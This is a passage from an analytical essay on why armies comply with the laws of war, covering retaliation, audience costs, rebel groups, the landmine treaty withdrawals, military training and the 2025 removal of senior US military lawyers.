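However, warring sides rarely chose not to respond to serious violations. Morrow found only 16 pairs in which one side complied fully while the other committed frequent major violations. In most of these, the compliant side had little means of retaliating. He counts seven as decisions not to retaliate, most of them involving the treatment of enemy wounded.

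Finally, Morrow asked whether retaliation spreads from one rule to another. If armies punished the mistreatment of prisoners by killing civilians, then when one side treated prisoners unusually badly, the other should have treated civilians unusually badly. He tested 28 such correlations. Five were statistically significant at the 10% level, when chance alone would produce about three, and two of the five were the opposite of what retaliation would predict. By contrast, a single army often behaved well or badly on several issues at once. Morrow describes this as some evidence, "albeit weak", that firewalls separate the issues. The test would miss occasional retaliation across issues, but it gives no sign of a regular practice. Firewalls, if they are real, are valuable because they mean a dispute over one rule need not destroy the others.

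### The shackled prisoners of 1942–43

A dispute between Germany and Britain over handcuffing prisoners shows how these factors work together. In August 1942 a mostly Canadian force raided the French port of Dieppe, and the Germans captured nearly 2,000 of the Canadians. They also captured orders to bind German prisoners. According to Time's *Men in Manacles*, the orders were meant to stop prisoners from destroying valuable information. Early in October a small British party raided the Channel Island of Sark, and the Germans accused it of tying up prisoners. Germany announced that it would put the men captured at Dieppe in irons from noon on 8 October.

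The two governments disagreed about what had happened. According to the wartime press report *German Threat*, the War Office in London replied that it had questioned all the German prisoners brought back from Dieppe, and that they "unanimously declared" that nobody had tied their hands. That may have been true of the men who reached Britain, but Legion Magazine quotes a Canadian gunner, Roland Gravel, who remembered instructions to tie captives' thumbs behind their backs and loop the cord around the neck. German witness statements cited in the ICRC's *The Shackling of Prisoners* also describe raiders tying up many Germans. The governments also disputed how many Germans the raiders had shot on Sark and why, according to the Evening Star's *Manacling of Prisoners* (1942).

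Germany wanted an apology and a promise never to bind prisoners again. When Britain refused, the Germans shackled 1,376 men. Two days later the British handcuffed the same number, 107 German officers and 1,269 other ranks, according to *Nazi Prisoners Shackled*, another press report of the time. Germany then trebled its number, as it had threatened. At one camp, Lamsdorf, guards bound another 800 prisoners, many of whom were not Canadians and had never been at Dieppe, according to the Prisoners of War Museum's *Prisoners bound as a result of the Dieppe Raid*. In Ontario, German officers rioted for three days when their Canadian guards tried to shackle some of them. On 18 October the German high command ordered its forces to kill captured commandos, even those in uniform who tried to surrender, and again cited the captured orders as justification.

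Retaliation also strained the alliance carrying it out. Churchill needed Canada's help because it held many of the German prisoners. *Allied Unshackling* (Bridley, 2014) describes tension over the policy among the British, Canadian and American governments, and *Men in Manacles* (Vance, 1995) concludes that Canada eventually persuaded Britain to stop.

On 8 December, neutral Switzerland, which carried messages between the two sides, proposed that all three governments unshackle their prisoners at the same time on 15 December. The Wairarapa Times-Age (1942) reported that Britain and Canada welcomed the idea and would unshackle theirs on 12 December, three days early. Germany kept its prisoners shackled, as the British foreign secretary, Anthony Eden, told Parliament the following April (*Shackling of Prisoners*). One member of Parliament asked whether it would be better to give way. When another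 complained that the matter was dragging on, the minister replied that "we have no control over the German government" (Hansard, *Chained Prisoners of War*).

Guards in the German camps gradually made the restraints less harsh and eventually treated them as a token. Late in 1943 Germany quietly gave up shackling. The ICRC account credits the constant efforts of the Red Cross with ending the cycle of reprisals. By then nobody had shackled a German prisoner in Britain or Canada for almost a year, so the threat of further British retaliation can't have kept up the pressure on Germany.

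The case matches several of Morrow's findings. The initial breach was partly disputed, the British responded within days, and joint ratification of the 1929 prisoners convention did not prevent a spiral. As Morrow's game between states allows, two governments can also lose very different amounts from mutual violation. British ministers had to answer questions from members of Parliament about the men in chains. The German government faced nothing similar and probably cared less about handcuffs on its own prisoners, so shackling equal numbers of men did not put equal pressure on the two governments.

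The quarrel stayed fairly narrow. Germany kept applying most of the convention to its Western prisoners, few of whom died in captivity, though the order to kill commandos was the grave exception.

### The law of reprisals

Neither government's shackling was lawful on its face, because the 1929 convention forbade reprisals against prisoners. Before the Second World War, though, lawyers generally accepted reprisals as a legitimate way to enforce the rules. Several treaties also contained a *si omnes* ("if all") clause, under which the rules applied only if every state in the war had joined, so a single non-member could release all the others from them. The Geneva Conventions of 1949 dropped such conditions and forbid reprisals against the wounded, prisoners, and civilians in enemy hands. Protocol I extends the ban to civilians in general. States retain only a narrow right of reprisal, chiefly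 to use forbidden methods against enemy forces, after a warning and in proportion to the original breach.

The moral case for the ban on reprisals is strong, because a reprisal usually falls on people who had nothing to do with the breach, like the prisoners at Lamsdorf who had never been near Dieppe. There is also a practical case. When the facts are in dispute, each side can call its own act a reprisal and the enemy's a crime, and the right to retaliate becomes an excuse for escalation.

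The lawyer Theodor Meron called this change the "humanization" of humanitarian law. On this view, a state owes people humane treatment whatever their government does, much as it owes them human rights. Peeler argues in *The Persistence of Reciprocity in International Humanitarian Law* that the change has gone less far than its supporters think. States removed the obvious forms of reciprocity from the treaties, but they kept rules about who qualifies for protection, and those rules can have a similar effect. Under Article 4 of the 1949 prisoners convention, for example, members of a militia qualify as prisoners of war only if, among other things, the militia follows the laws of war. A state that faces irregular fighters who ignore those laws can therefore deny them prisoner-of-war status and claim to be applying the treaty.

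Peeler distinguishes this "legal reciprocity", which states write into a treaty, from "strategic reciprocity", which governments practise whatever the treaty requires. In *Expectations of Reciprocity in the Law of Armed Conflict* (2016), the thesis that preceded the book, Peeler points out that a government may also practise strategic reciprocity by protecting enemies to whom it has no clear legal duty, in the hope that they will treat its own soldiers better.

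His main evidence is a contrast between two American decisions. In Vietnam, the United States treated captured Viet Cong fighters as prisoners of war, although the Viet Cong did not follow the rules. After the attacks of September 2001, it refused that status to captured members of al-Qaeda and the Taliban. Peeler argues that the United States had more to fear from retaliation in Vietnam, because the Viet Cong and North Vietnam held American prisoners and could hurt them, while al-Qaeda and the Taliban held few or none.

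The explanation fits both cases, but with only two cases, many other explanations could fit too. The Bush administration also wanted intelligence from interrogations, and many officials thought the convention's limits would hinder that. Peeler reports that those who made the decision had argued for most of their public lives against giving the status to fighters who break the rules, which looks more like conviction than a calculation about how many Americans the enemy held. In both wars, the decision also concerned irregular fighters, whose status was open to argument, so the contrast is weaker evidence of how governments treat captured regular soldiers.

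Meron and Peeler disagree partly because Meron describes what the law requires, while Peeler asks when governments are willing to apply it. A duty can be unconditional in law even though governments are more careful to honour it when the enemy can retaliate.

Morrow's findings raise the possibility that an enemy may exploit a state that keeps the rules unilaterally, which would be a problem for the unconditional view. Compliance was worst in pairs where only one side had ratified, and worse still when that side was a democracy. Morrow takes this as a sign that unilateral restraint does harm. But there were few cases, most of the differences between democracies and other states were not statistically significant, and a state that refuses to ratify may already have been planning violations. The comparison can't show that the enemy would have behaved better if the ratifying state had threatened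 to retaliate.

Some governments have kept retaliation as an option. When Britain ratified Protocol I in 1998, it reserved the right to answer serious and deliberate attacks on its civilians with measures the protocol otherwise forbids, but only after a formal warning and a decision at the highest level of government.

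## Reputation and pressure from outsiders

A warring government may also hold back because people outside the fighting would punish it for a breach. For this to work, the government must first make a public promise, for example by ratifying a treaty. If it breaks the promise, somebody has to find out, and an audience has to object and punish the government in a way that hurts it.

The pressure can fail at every step. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a breach has a 50% chance of becoming known, that outsiders who learn of it object half the time, and that those who object penalize the government half the time. The government is then penalized for one breach in eight, so the penalty must be more than eight times the gain to deter it.

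### Voters

Audience costs should matter most to leaders who can lose an election. This fits Morrow's finding that ratification was associated with restraint only in democracies, and that democracies which had not ratified behaved worst. In the IILJ draft, only the issue at stake and the enemy's conduct under joint ratification have larger effects on compliance than a democracy's own ratification.

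Reservations, the exceptions that states attach when they ratify a treaty, show a similar split between democracies and non-democracies. Non-democracies with a reservation committed somewhat more violations than those without one. Democracies with a reservation complied slightly better than those without, though that difference may be due to chance. Morrow suggests that a non-democracy's reservation is a sign that it will not fully comply, while a democracy makes one because it takes the treaty seriously and wants to settle a specific problem with the text.

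Democracies that had not ratified a treaty did not behave better, though they should have if voters simply disliked cruelty. Morrow suggests that voters may treat ratification as a guide to which promises their leaders should keep, or that democracies may be more used to obeying the law. His data cannot separate these explanations or rule out the selection problem. Both explanations also depend on the assumption that an enemy's violations release a democracy from its promise, because democracies retaliated too. Chilton adds that the division between democracies and other states does not come from Morrow's own theory. Valentino and colleagues found no evidence that ratification reduced the deliberate killing of civilians, even by democracies.

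A survey experiment avoids the selection problem, because the researcher decides at random who hears about the law. Chilton's *Using Experiments to Study the Influence of International Law*, an early poster, sets out one such design. Respondents read that rebels had attacked the capital of an American ally, and that the US president bombed them until they took shelter in civilians' homes. One group read nothing about the law. The other groups read one of three statements about failing to distinguish civilians from combatants:

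- it violates norms of international law;
- it violates treaties the United States has signed;
- it violates international norms, but the United States has not ratified the relevant treaties.

In some versions the president then stopped the bombing, and the rebels overthrew the ally. In others the president continued, civilians died and the ally survived. Respondents rated the president's handling of the situation on a scale from 1 to 7. If the law creates an audience cost, a president who keeps bombing should get lower ratings from respondents who have just read that a treaty forbids it.

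In the published experiment, Chilton found only qualified support for this mechanism. The results suggest that democracies may comply when they expect reciprocity. If so, voters care about compliance partly because they expect the enemy to comply in return, and they will press their leaders least when the enemy is already breaking the rules. Ratings of an imaginary president are also weak evidence that a real one would lose an election for breaking them.

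Other surveys differ on how much Americans care. Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino found them fairly insensitive to attacks on civilians and to the taboo on nuclear weapons. Carpenter and Montgomery repeated one of the main questions with variations and got more hopeful answers. In *Americans to Trump*, published by OpenGlobalRights, they object that the original scenarios never mentioned the law or ethics of attacking civilians, and report that most Americans respect the Geneva Conventions. Dill and Schubiger, in *Attitudes toward the Use of Force*, asked 3,000 Americans to trade off military advantage, moral principles and legal demands, and the answers largely matched the core of the law.

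The surveys may contribute to the bleaker results. *Breaking Bad?* reports that asking Americans for their preferences about war crimes worsens their understanding of their country's obligations, and that telling them about earlier findings can inflate support for such crimes. Wallace's *Condemning or Condoning the Perpetrators* found that, in countries that have been through war, people who knew the laws of war were less likely to support abuses. The link was stronger for the treatment of prisoners than for attacks on civilians. This is only a correlation, and people who learn about the law may have been more humane to begin with.

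In 2004 the American network CBS broadcast photographs of soldiers abusing detainees at Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq, and support for the war fell sharply. Inkstick's *Deep Dive* describes a dissertation by a researcher named Roblin, who ran six survey experiments and argues that the fall had little to do with law. On this view, Americans were automatically revolted by cruelty to defenceless people. If so, voters can punish a breach without knowing the rule, but they may need to see the breach, and most breaches are not photographed.

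### Allies and trading partners

A government at war usually depends on other countries for weapons, trade or diplomatic support, and those countries can attach conditions. Prorok and Appel's *Compliance with International Humanitarian Law* (2014) argues that outsiders apply pressure when they are willing and able to. Democracies are more likely to be willing because they value human rights and the rule of law. Allies, trading partners and fellow members of international organisations can apply pressure because they have something to withdraw. So a state that has ratified the Hague or Geneva bans on attacking civilians should comply with them better if it has strong democratic partners. Prorok and Appel tested this on all wars between states from 1900 to 2003 and found strong support.

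Valentino and colleagues did not find any effect of treaty membership over the same years, but the two results are compatible. If membership restrains only states that have strong democratic partners, the average effect over all members may be too small to detect.

In a later version of the argument, also tested on the wars of 1900 to 2003, the partners that matter are those that have ratified the treaties. States killed fewer civilians when these partners dominated their alliances and trade.

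Both tests use a state's ties as a proxy for pressure, without direct evidence that anyone made a threat. A government that already cares about civilians may also prefer allies that do, in which case the alliance would result from its restraint rather than cause it. The later analysis adds measures of how similar the partners are, which reduces this problem but probably does not remove it. And because every state now belongs to the Geneva Conventions, the number of members among a state's partners is no longer a good guide to who would object to a breach.

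Public opinion in the partner countries seems to favour some pressure. In 2019, about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain and France read about an imaginary civil war. On a scale from 0 to 1, their average approval of either side was 0.55 to 0.60 if it followed the laws of war and 0.35 to 0.40 if it violated them. They were much less keen on major commitments such as sending troops. Among Americans, 16% wanted to send troops to support rebels who kept the rules, compared with 8.5% for rebels who broke them. Keeping the rules nearly doubled support for sending troops, but a rebel leader still could not count on receiving them.

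### Armed groups that want recognition

Rebels cannot ratify the Geneva Conventions, but many want foreign governments to accept them as a future government or a legitimate party. Jo's *Compliant Rebels* studies groups active between 1989 and 2009 and argues that those seeking legitimacy comply more. Jo looks for three signs that a group seeks legitimacy: a political programme, close ties with civilians, and foreign sponsors who care about human rights.

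One of her examples is the Farabundo Martí National Liberation Front (FMLN) in El Salvador, which published a defence of its methods as consistent with humanitarian norms in 1988 and signed a human rights agreement with the government in 1990. The FMLN did kidnap and kill people, but a UN truth commission attributed the vast majority of abuses in the war to the Salvadoran military. The FMLN later became a lasting political party. By contrast, the Revolutionary United Front (RUF) in Sierra Leone massacred about 6,000 people in the capital, Freetown, in January 1999, and won 2% of the vote after the war.

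The pattern is believable, but it is uncertain how much the law contributes to it. A group that lives among civilians depends on them for food, information and recruits, so it would have reason to treat them well even without a treaty.

Sponsors can restrain rebels only if the association harms the sponsors. Levy and co-authors build this into a model in which a sponsor sympathises with a rebel group but faces penalties from foreign audiences ("audience costs") if the group attacks civilians. They assume that a group loses less from attacking military targets as it grows stronger, while its losses from attacking civilians, mostly of support, stay about the same. Weak groups therefore have more reason to attack civilians.

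Some groups go further and sign pledges. Geneva Call, a Swiss organisation, invites armed groups to sign a "deed of commitment" that bans anti-personnel mines, and fifty groups from ten countries had done so by the end of 2014. Signatories agree to let Geneva Call visit and verify compliance, which is more inspection than most governments accept in wartime. But the visits depend on the group's cooperation, and Geneva Call's main sanction is to publicise a breach. In Sudan, the Sudan People's Liberation Movement signed in October 2001, and the government it was fighting joined the landmine treaty two years later. The timing fits the idea that a rebel pledge makes it easier for a government to give up its own mines, but doesn't prove it.

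The United Nations publishes a list of groups that use child soldiers, and some groups work with humanitarian organisations to get off it. UN officials also negotiate action plans with armed groups to end the practice. In *Reforming Rebels*, Jo (2019) describes these negotiations as a unique step for an organisation of states. About 60 of the world's roughly 300 rebel groups were still using children when Jo wrote *Compliant Rebels*.

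A signature is weak evidence of restraint, because the groups that sign are probably those that expect to gain from good conduct. Letting outsiders into a prison demands more of a group, and fewer groups do it. Jo writes that 30% of rebel groups have at some point let the ICRC monitor their detention sites, but the footnote to that figure gives 47 of 251 groups, which is 19%.

### Prosecution

Courts could punish commanders individually, and a commander who ignores voters and allies might still fear prison, but the record gives little reason to rely on that fear.

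The IILJ draft opens with a case from Fukuoka. On 15 August 1945, after hearing the emperor's broadcast of Japan's surrender, a group of officers led by Colonel Yoshinao Sato took seventeen captured American airmen out of the city and beheaded them. The Allies had publicly promised in July to punish cruelty to prisoners, and the officers knew the Allies had won. In 1948 Sato and 24 others were found guilty. Nine of them received death sentences, which General Douglas MacArthur commuted in 1950.

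The Yugoslav tribunal had existed for two years when Bosnian Serb forces killed about 8,000 men and boys at Srebrenica in 1995. The RUF attacked Freetown before the creation of the special court that convicted three of its senior commanders in 2009, so the commanders could not have feared that court in particular. The International Criminal Court indicted Joseph Kony, the leader of the Lord's Resistance Army in Uganda, but he stayed free and his group kept committing atrocities.

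These cases show that the prospect of trial often fails to deter, but not how often it succeeds, because a commander who holds back for fear of prison leaves no crime to count. Trials are also rare and slow, and they mostly reach people who have lost power, so a leader who expects to win the war has much less reason to fear one.

### Secrecy, patrons and rewards for breaking the rules

Many breaches never become public because reporting is confidential and battlefields are closed. Others become public but bring little punishment because a powerful ally protects the violator. In May 2014, Russia and China vetoed a Security Council resolution that would have referred the war in Syria to the International Criminal Court. The theory behind Prorok and Appel's results also implies that a government has little to lose by killing civilians if its main partners don't mind.

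Audiences sometimes reward violations. *Rewarding Bad Behavior* (Thomas 2014) examined whether rebels in African conflicts who use terrorism are more likely to get negotiations with the government. Jo summarises the results as showing that terrorist tactics were more effective at extracting concessions. Voters can also side with the offender. When an American court martial convicted Lieutenant William Calley in 1971 of murdering villagers at My Lai in Vietnam, there was a public outcry on his behalf, and President Nixon had him moved from a military prison to house arrest.

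A government may even break a rule to influence the enemy's voters. The Enemy Airmen Act of 1942 allowed Japan to execute captured bomber crews. Sato testified that the law was meant to frighten American mothers and start an anti-war movement.

### The landmine withdrawals

The Ottawa Treaty bans anti-personnel mines and binds its members even against an enemy that has not joined, so a member can't threaten to lay mines in return without breaking its promise. The ban therefore depends heavily on stigma, the shared view that no decent army uses these weapons. 122 countries signed the treaty on 3 and 4 December 1997, but Russia never joined.

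In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, announced that they would leave the Ottawa Treaty. The last withdrawal, Poland's, took effect on 20 February 2026, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026). *Från umbärlig till nödvändig?*, a study by the Swedish Defence Research Agency (FOI), traces the Finnish decision to political shifts in Finland and the United States and to Finland's population and economy. It concludes that the most important cause was a new assessment of Russian strategy and tactics in light of the war in Ukraine.

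Finland plans to buy a million mines for €100 million, with contracts by late 2027 and production from 2028. *Finland's plan to acquire one million landmines* (Overton, 2026) warns of civilian casualties and a reversal of decades of humanitarian progress. A pressure group has written to the UN secretary-general, EU officials, the Red Cross and foreign ministers to try to stop the Finnish and Polish purchases, as reported in *Painostuskampanja yrittää estää Suomen ja Puolan miinahankinnat* (Perttula, 2026). *Finland's Landmine U-Turn Raises Questions About Its Global AI Control Push* (Zaghloul, 2026) asks whether the decision undermines Finland's campaign for international controls on AI. This criticism damages Finland's reputation, but the damage seems to matter much less than the fear of a Russian invasion.

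The most concrete consequence for Finland may be friction with an ally. Sweden is still a member of the treaty and interprets it strictly, and FOI expects this to complicate the two countries' close military cooperation. That gives them a reason to find a workaround, but probably doesn't give Finland a reason to rejoin.

The five governments gave notice and left openly, as the treaty allows, so nobody could accuse them of breaking a promise. Ukraine did not have that option, because a state that gives notice during a war stays bound until the war ends. It says instead that it has "suspended" the treaty for the duration of the war, which Canada, the UN and legal experts say the treaty does not permit. Ukraine's search for a legal justification suggests that the stigma still has some force, and about 160 states remain members. But most of them do not expect a Russian attack, so their continued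 membership is a much easier test of the ban than the one Finland and its neighbours faced.

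## Military training and discipline

Voters, allies and courts put pressure on governments, but soldiers decide whether to shoot a man who has put his hands up. A government that ratifies a treaty promises that thousands of armed, tired and frightened people will follow its rules, and it can't keep that promise unless they do. Soldiers had acted against policy in half of the cases in Morrow and Jo's data where an army broke the rules. If an army can turn the rules into orders and habits, its soldiers might follow them whatever the enemy does, even when nobody outside the unit is watching.

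### How a treaty becomes an order

*Towards effective military training in international humanitarian law* notes that the Geneva Conventions require states to teach the law to their troops but leave each state to decide how. In a well-organised army, a manual restates the treaties in military terms. Commanders then issue rules of engagement, which tell soldiers in a particular operation when and against whom they may use force. These rules can be stricter than the law. In Afghanistan, NATO commanders asked for "courageous restraint", which meant forgoing some lawful attacks. They had a military reason to do so. Terry and McQuinn, in *The Roots of Restraint in War*, cite research showing that support for the Taliban rose when the international force harmed Afghan civilians, while the international force gained no support when the Taliban harmed them.

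Drills make the rules routine, so a soldier who takes a prisoner disarms him, searches him and sends him to the rear without thinking about the law. Legal advisers help with decisions that drills don't cover, such as whether an air strike would kill too many civilians for what it would achieve. Protocol I requires its parties to make such advisers available, but the commander still decides.

Soldiers must refuse plainly criminal orders. Commanders who learn of a violation must stop and report it, and courts-martial, the military's own criminal courts, can try the offenders. Morrow's model of discipline suggests that an army gains little by enforcing these rules half-heartedly.

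Some military training and procedures are meant to prevent carelessness. The American military's investigation of the Kunduz hospital strike found that the aircrew mistook the hospital for a building held by insurgents and fired even though it didn't match the description they had been given. The crew was too inexperienced for the mission. Better checking of the target might have saved the hospital, though more legal training probably would not have.

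### Knowing the rules is not enough

The ICRC once put much of its effort into making the law better known. In *The Roots of Behaviour in War*, a study for the ICRC, Muñoz-Rojas and Frésard (2004) examined whether this was likely to work. They questioned about a hundred current and former fighters in each of Bosnia and Herzegovina, Colombia, Georgia and the Republic of the Congo. They also drew on an earlier survey of some 15,000 civilians and combatants in 15 war zones.

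People almost everywhere accepted the general rules, such as the rule that armies must not attack civilians. They agreed less about specific questions, such as whether fighters may attack civilians who help the enemy. Many fighters also argued that the enemy's violations released them from the rules, so reciprocity can undo training as well as support it.

Muñoz-Rojas and Frésard explain the gap by "moral disengagement", in which people switch off their own standards. A fighter may see himself as the real victim, call a massacre a mopping-up operation, or think of the enemy as vermin. He shares responsibility with his unit, and his superiors seem to bear the rest. Each violation also makes the next one easier, because stopping would mean admitting that the earlier ones were wrong. Fighters who have already found excuses may even use their knowledge of the law to defend their crimes.

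The two researchers concluded that armies need training, strict orders and effective punishment, and that the ICRC should teach the law rather than moral values. They argued that a legal rule draws a clear line, whereas people can bend values to fit the circumstances.

But the study's claims about how fighters apply the law are based on what they said they intended to do, not on observed conduct. The study is good evidence that people can approve of a rule and still expect to break it, but it can't show how often they did break it or whether punishment would have stopped them.

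### Restraint as part of a soldier's identity

The ICRC's 2018 study, which Terry and McQuinn wrote up, reversed the advice about values. It covered eight armed forces and groups in Australia, the Philippines, Colombia, Mali and South Sudan. Terry and McQuinn distinguish three reasons a soldier might follow a norm. He may be calculating the chance of punishment, want to fit in with his unit, or have come to see the norm as part of who he is. They argue that the last reason is the most durable, because a soldier who thinks killing prisoners is "not who we are" has a reason to hold back even when his officers are far away and the enemy is killing prisoners.

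The political scientist Andrew Bell surveyed 409 soldiers in the Australian army and 1,030 in the Philippine army. In one experiment, Australian soldiers had to advise their commander whether to attack a bomb-maker in a residential area, where civilians would probably die. Some learned that the unit's legal officer thought the attack unlawful, some that most of their comrades thought it unethical, some both, and some neither. Each kind of information influenced officers more than other ranks, and officers' support for the attack fell most when they received both. In another experiment, Bell varied the share of comrades who objected. Soldiers became more cautious as the share rose, but increases beyond half had less effect, which suggests that trainers don't need to persuade everyone in a unit.

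Who teaches the rules also matters. Soldiers in both armies generally rated military lawyers poorly as instructors because the lawyers lacked combat experience, and junior soldiers took their example mostly from junior sergeants and corporals. Soldiers said that army values influenced them more than the threat of punishment did.

These results concern attitudes. The claim that identity lasts longer than fear as a motive is inferred from soldiers' own explanations, and people may prefer to think of themselves as honourable rather than afraid of prison.

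The Colombian part of the study comes closer to measuring behavior. The Revolutionary Armed Forces of Colombia (FARC), a guerrilla army, tried to make obeying its ban on rape part of its members' identity, and the available data suggest that they committed far less rape than the country's paramilitaries. These figures are uncertain because victims often do not report rape. The FARC also punished rape with death, so it is impossible to say how much of the restraint came from identity.

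Two training exercises tested how exhausted cadets would act. At Australia's Royal Military College, instructors kept cadets short of food and sleep for a week and then tried to draw them into simulated unlawful acts. Many went along, and were shocked when they later heard recordings of themselves. In a Norwegian study published in 2001, researchers kept 44 cadets awake for five days and then ordered them to fire on a camp full of what looked like dummies. The figures were living people, who began to move before the order came. The cadets did not know that their weapons could not fire. Twenty-six pulled the trigger, including eleven who had noticed something odd. Sixteen of the eighteen who held back had seen that the people were alive, but only one of them tried to warn the others.

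These exercises suggest that training which works on a rested soldier may fail when he is exhausted, although some cadets may have trusted their instructors not to let them kill anyone.

### What training changes

An army using force often has to choose between achieving its military goal, keeping its own soldiers safe, and keeping civilians safe. Bell (2022), in *Combatant socialization and norms of restraint*, calls this the "combatant's trilemma". Ratner, in *How to Train Your Dragoon*, illustrates it with an enemy outpost next to a family's house. An air strike destroys the outpost at no risk to the soldiers but may kill the family. An assault on foot spares the family but puts the soldiers in danger. If the army leaves the outpost alone, everyone is safe for now, but the enemy still holds it.

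Bell used these choices to measure the effect of officer training in the United States. He compared cadets at West Point, the army's four-year academy, with those in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps (ROTC), who train part-time at civilian universities. Civilian students served as a control group.

| View | West Point, first to final year | ROTC, first to final year | Civilian students |
|---|---|---|---|
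| Killing a civilian is justified to accomplish the mission | Less agreement | Less agreement | No clear change |
| Killing a civilian is justified to save a soldier | From agreement to disagreement | No clear change | No clear change |
| I would risk my unit's safety to limit civilian deaths | More agreement | No clear change | No clear change |

Part-time training made cadets less willing to trade civilians' lives for military gain, but only West Point made cadets more willing to put their own soldiers at risk. Accepting that risk is the harder part of the trilemma, because their comrades bear it.

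New cadets at the two institutions held similar views, which makes it less likely that West Point simply attracts more scrupulous people. However, Bell surveyed different cadets at the start and end of training instead of following the same people through it, so some of the change could come from cadets dropping out. The cadets also studied law, ethics and army values together, and lived among officers who were supposed to practise them, so it is hard to say how much the law itself contributed. Bell, Gift and Monten (2022), in *The moral foundations of restraint*, surveyed cadets in 12 ROTC battalions and found that Democrats and Republicans differed over protecting civilians, and that some of this gap remained after training.

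Bell studied conduct by asking veterans of Iraq and Afghanistan about their former leaders and units. They reported that West Point graduates enforced the laws of war more than other officers did, though the two groups enforced other rules about equally. West Point graduates also seemed to put more emphasis on ethics and protecting civilians, but those differences were not statistically significant. Units whose leaders talked about protecting civilians as part of being an American soldier were much more likely to make it a priority, even after Bell controlled for enemy threat, unit discipline and other conditions.

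The last result is weaker evidence than it appears, because each veteran described both the leader and the unit. A veteran who remembers the commander as good will probably remember the unit as good too. Surveys of soldiers also have to verify that the respondents are soldiers. In *Fraud in Online Surveys*, Bell and Gift (2023) hired a well-known research firm to reach a specialised group and found that more than 81% of the respondents seemed to have lied about their credentials. There is no evidence that the veterans' survey had this problem.

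Terry and McQuinn mention one analysis by Bell that used conflict data instead of memories. It found that, after allowing for officers' ability as combat leaders, units in Iraq and Afghanistan used less violence against civilians if their officers had received more intensive training in restraint. This is the most direct evidence that training changes conduct, although armies do not assign officers to units at random, and the units may have had different missions.

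A short course may help too. In late 2007 an American general in Iraq ordered ethics training for his whole division. Commanders taught their subordinates, who taught theirs, in sessions of 60 to 90 minutes built around clips from war films such as *Platoon*. For *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment* (2011), Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues anonymously surveyed soldiers from one brigade of about 3,500, 397 before the training and 421 about three months after it. The share who admitted unnecessarily damaging or destroying private property fell from 13.6% to 5.0%. The share willing to report a comrade for mistreating a non-combatant rose from 36% to 59%.

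Those are large changes after about an hour of discussion, and the first is a change in self-reported behaviour. But the study had no untrained brigade for comparison. Violence in Iraq fell sharply during those months, and Warner and colleagues found that heavy combat was the strongest predictor of misconduct. Soldiers who had just heard their commander condemn such acts may also have been less willing to admit to them.

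### Where discipline fails

Discipline gets bad orders carried out as efficiently as good ones. In October 1941 the commander of a German battalion in occupied Belarus ordered his three company commanders to kill all the Jews in their areas. One obeyed at once. Another refused, saying he would not burden his men with the task. The third stalled until the order came in writing, then had his first sergeant carry it out while he busied himself with paperwork. A duty to refuse unlawful orders relies on people like the second officer, and it does little for the victims in districts where the officer obeys.

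The duty to refuse unlawful orders is also narrow. Most armies expect a soldier to presume that an order is lawful unless it is obviously criminal, because an army in which everyone debates orders cannot fight. A soldier who wrongly refuses can go to prison. So the duty works best for clear rules, such as the ban on shooting prisoners, and is of little use for judging proportionality, because a private cannot know what the commander knew. Soldiers may also commit violations without being ordered to. Muñoz-Rojas and Frésard think violations come more often from silence, or from a hint that nobody will mind, than from explicit commands. Morrow and Jo's data suggest that this is less true of the worst conduct, which was nearly always state policy.

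Small units develop their own customs, which can override the official ones. In 2020 Australia's Brereton inquiry reported credible information about 23 incidents in which special forces in Afghanistan had unlawfully killed prisoners or civilians. Some soldiers carried "throwdowns", spare weapons or radios to place beside a body so that photographs would show a legitimate target. The practice probably began as a way to avoid awkward questions about lawful killings, but soldiers later used it to hide murders. None of them claimed ignorance of the law. The inquiry blamed a "warrior culture" that a group of experienced sergeants and corporals had spread, the same ranks whose example Bell found most influential with junior soldiers.

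The loyalty that makes soldiers fight for one another also makes them keep quiet about abuses. In a 2006 survey of 1,320 American soldiers in Iraq, cited by Warner and colleagues, only 44% said they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent non-combatant. Canadian researchers asked troops deployed to Afghanistan a slightly different question. Depending on the task force, between 73% and 92% said they would or might report the mistreatment of non-combatants, and between 85% and 97% said they would or might step in to stop it. Soldiers may be more willing to step in because it feels like helping a friend, while reporting feels like betrayal. These answers again describe only what soldiers said they would do, and most of the Norwegian cadets who saw living targets said nothing.

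Armed groups without a firm hierarchy have far fewer means of training and disciplining their fighters. Terry and McQuinn place groups on a scale from centralised armies to bands of herders who take up arms and then go home. Most of today's non-state groups are loose alliances whose local commanders make their own decisions, often without written rules, so a promise from the leadership may not bind anyone. Influence over such groups tends to come from outsiders such as elders, clerics or financial backers.

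Central control does not guarantee restraint, though, because discipline makes fighters do what their leaders want. The FARC had stricter discipline than its smaller rival, the National Liberation Army (ELN), and was better at stopping fighters from committing crimes on their own initiative. Yet relative to its size, it committed seven times as many massacres of civilians, planted ten times as many landmines and recruited four times as many children. Most of the FARC's violence came from orders, and its leaders regarded some civilians as class enemies.

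### The removal of senior American military lawyers

On 21 February 2025 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced he was replacing the judge advocates general of the army, navy and air force. These officers head each service's legal corps, which advises commanders and runs much of the military justice system. Hegseth said he did not want lawyers to be roadblocks to the president's orders. American law forbids defence officials to interfere with these lawyers' independent advice, but does not protect the lawyers from dismissal.

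From September 2025, American forces attacked boats in the Caribbean that the administration said were carrying drugs. The administration claimed to be in an armed conflict with drug cartels. Many outside lawyers replied that smuggling is a crime, not an armed attack, so the laws of war did not permit killing the crews. In the first operation, on 2 September, a second strike killed survivors of the first. The White House said the admiral in command had acted lawfully to make sure the boat was destroyed. The Pentagon's manual on the laws of war cites an order to fire on the shipwrecked as an example of a clearly illegal one.

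The dismissals alone do not explain the strikes. The administration relied on an opinion from the Justice Department, which could have overruled the former judge advocates general as well. NBC News reported in November 2025 that the senior military lawyer at the responsible command had questioned the legality of the strikes before they began, and that more senior officials had overridden him. If so, he did what he was trained to do, but a legal adviser has no veto. The dismissals probably did make objecting riskier, since every military lawyer could see that the most senior ones had been removed.

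Punishment depends on political leaders too. In November 2019 President Trump pardoned two army officers, one convicted of murder in Afghanistan and the other awaiting trial for a separate murder there. He also restored the rank of Edward Gallagher, a Navy SEAL chief whose men had reported him. A court-martial had acquitted Gallagher of murder but convicted him of posing for a photograph with a corpse. Soldiers who consider reporting a comrade now know that they may face their unit's anger without the report leading to any lasting punishment.

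### What lets a profession restrain its members

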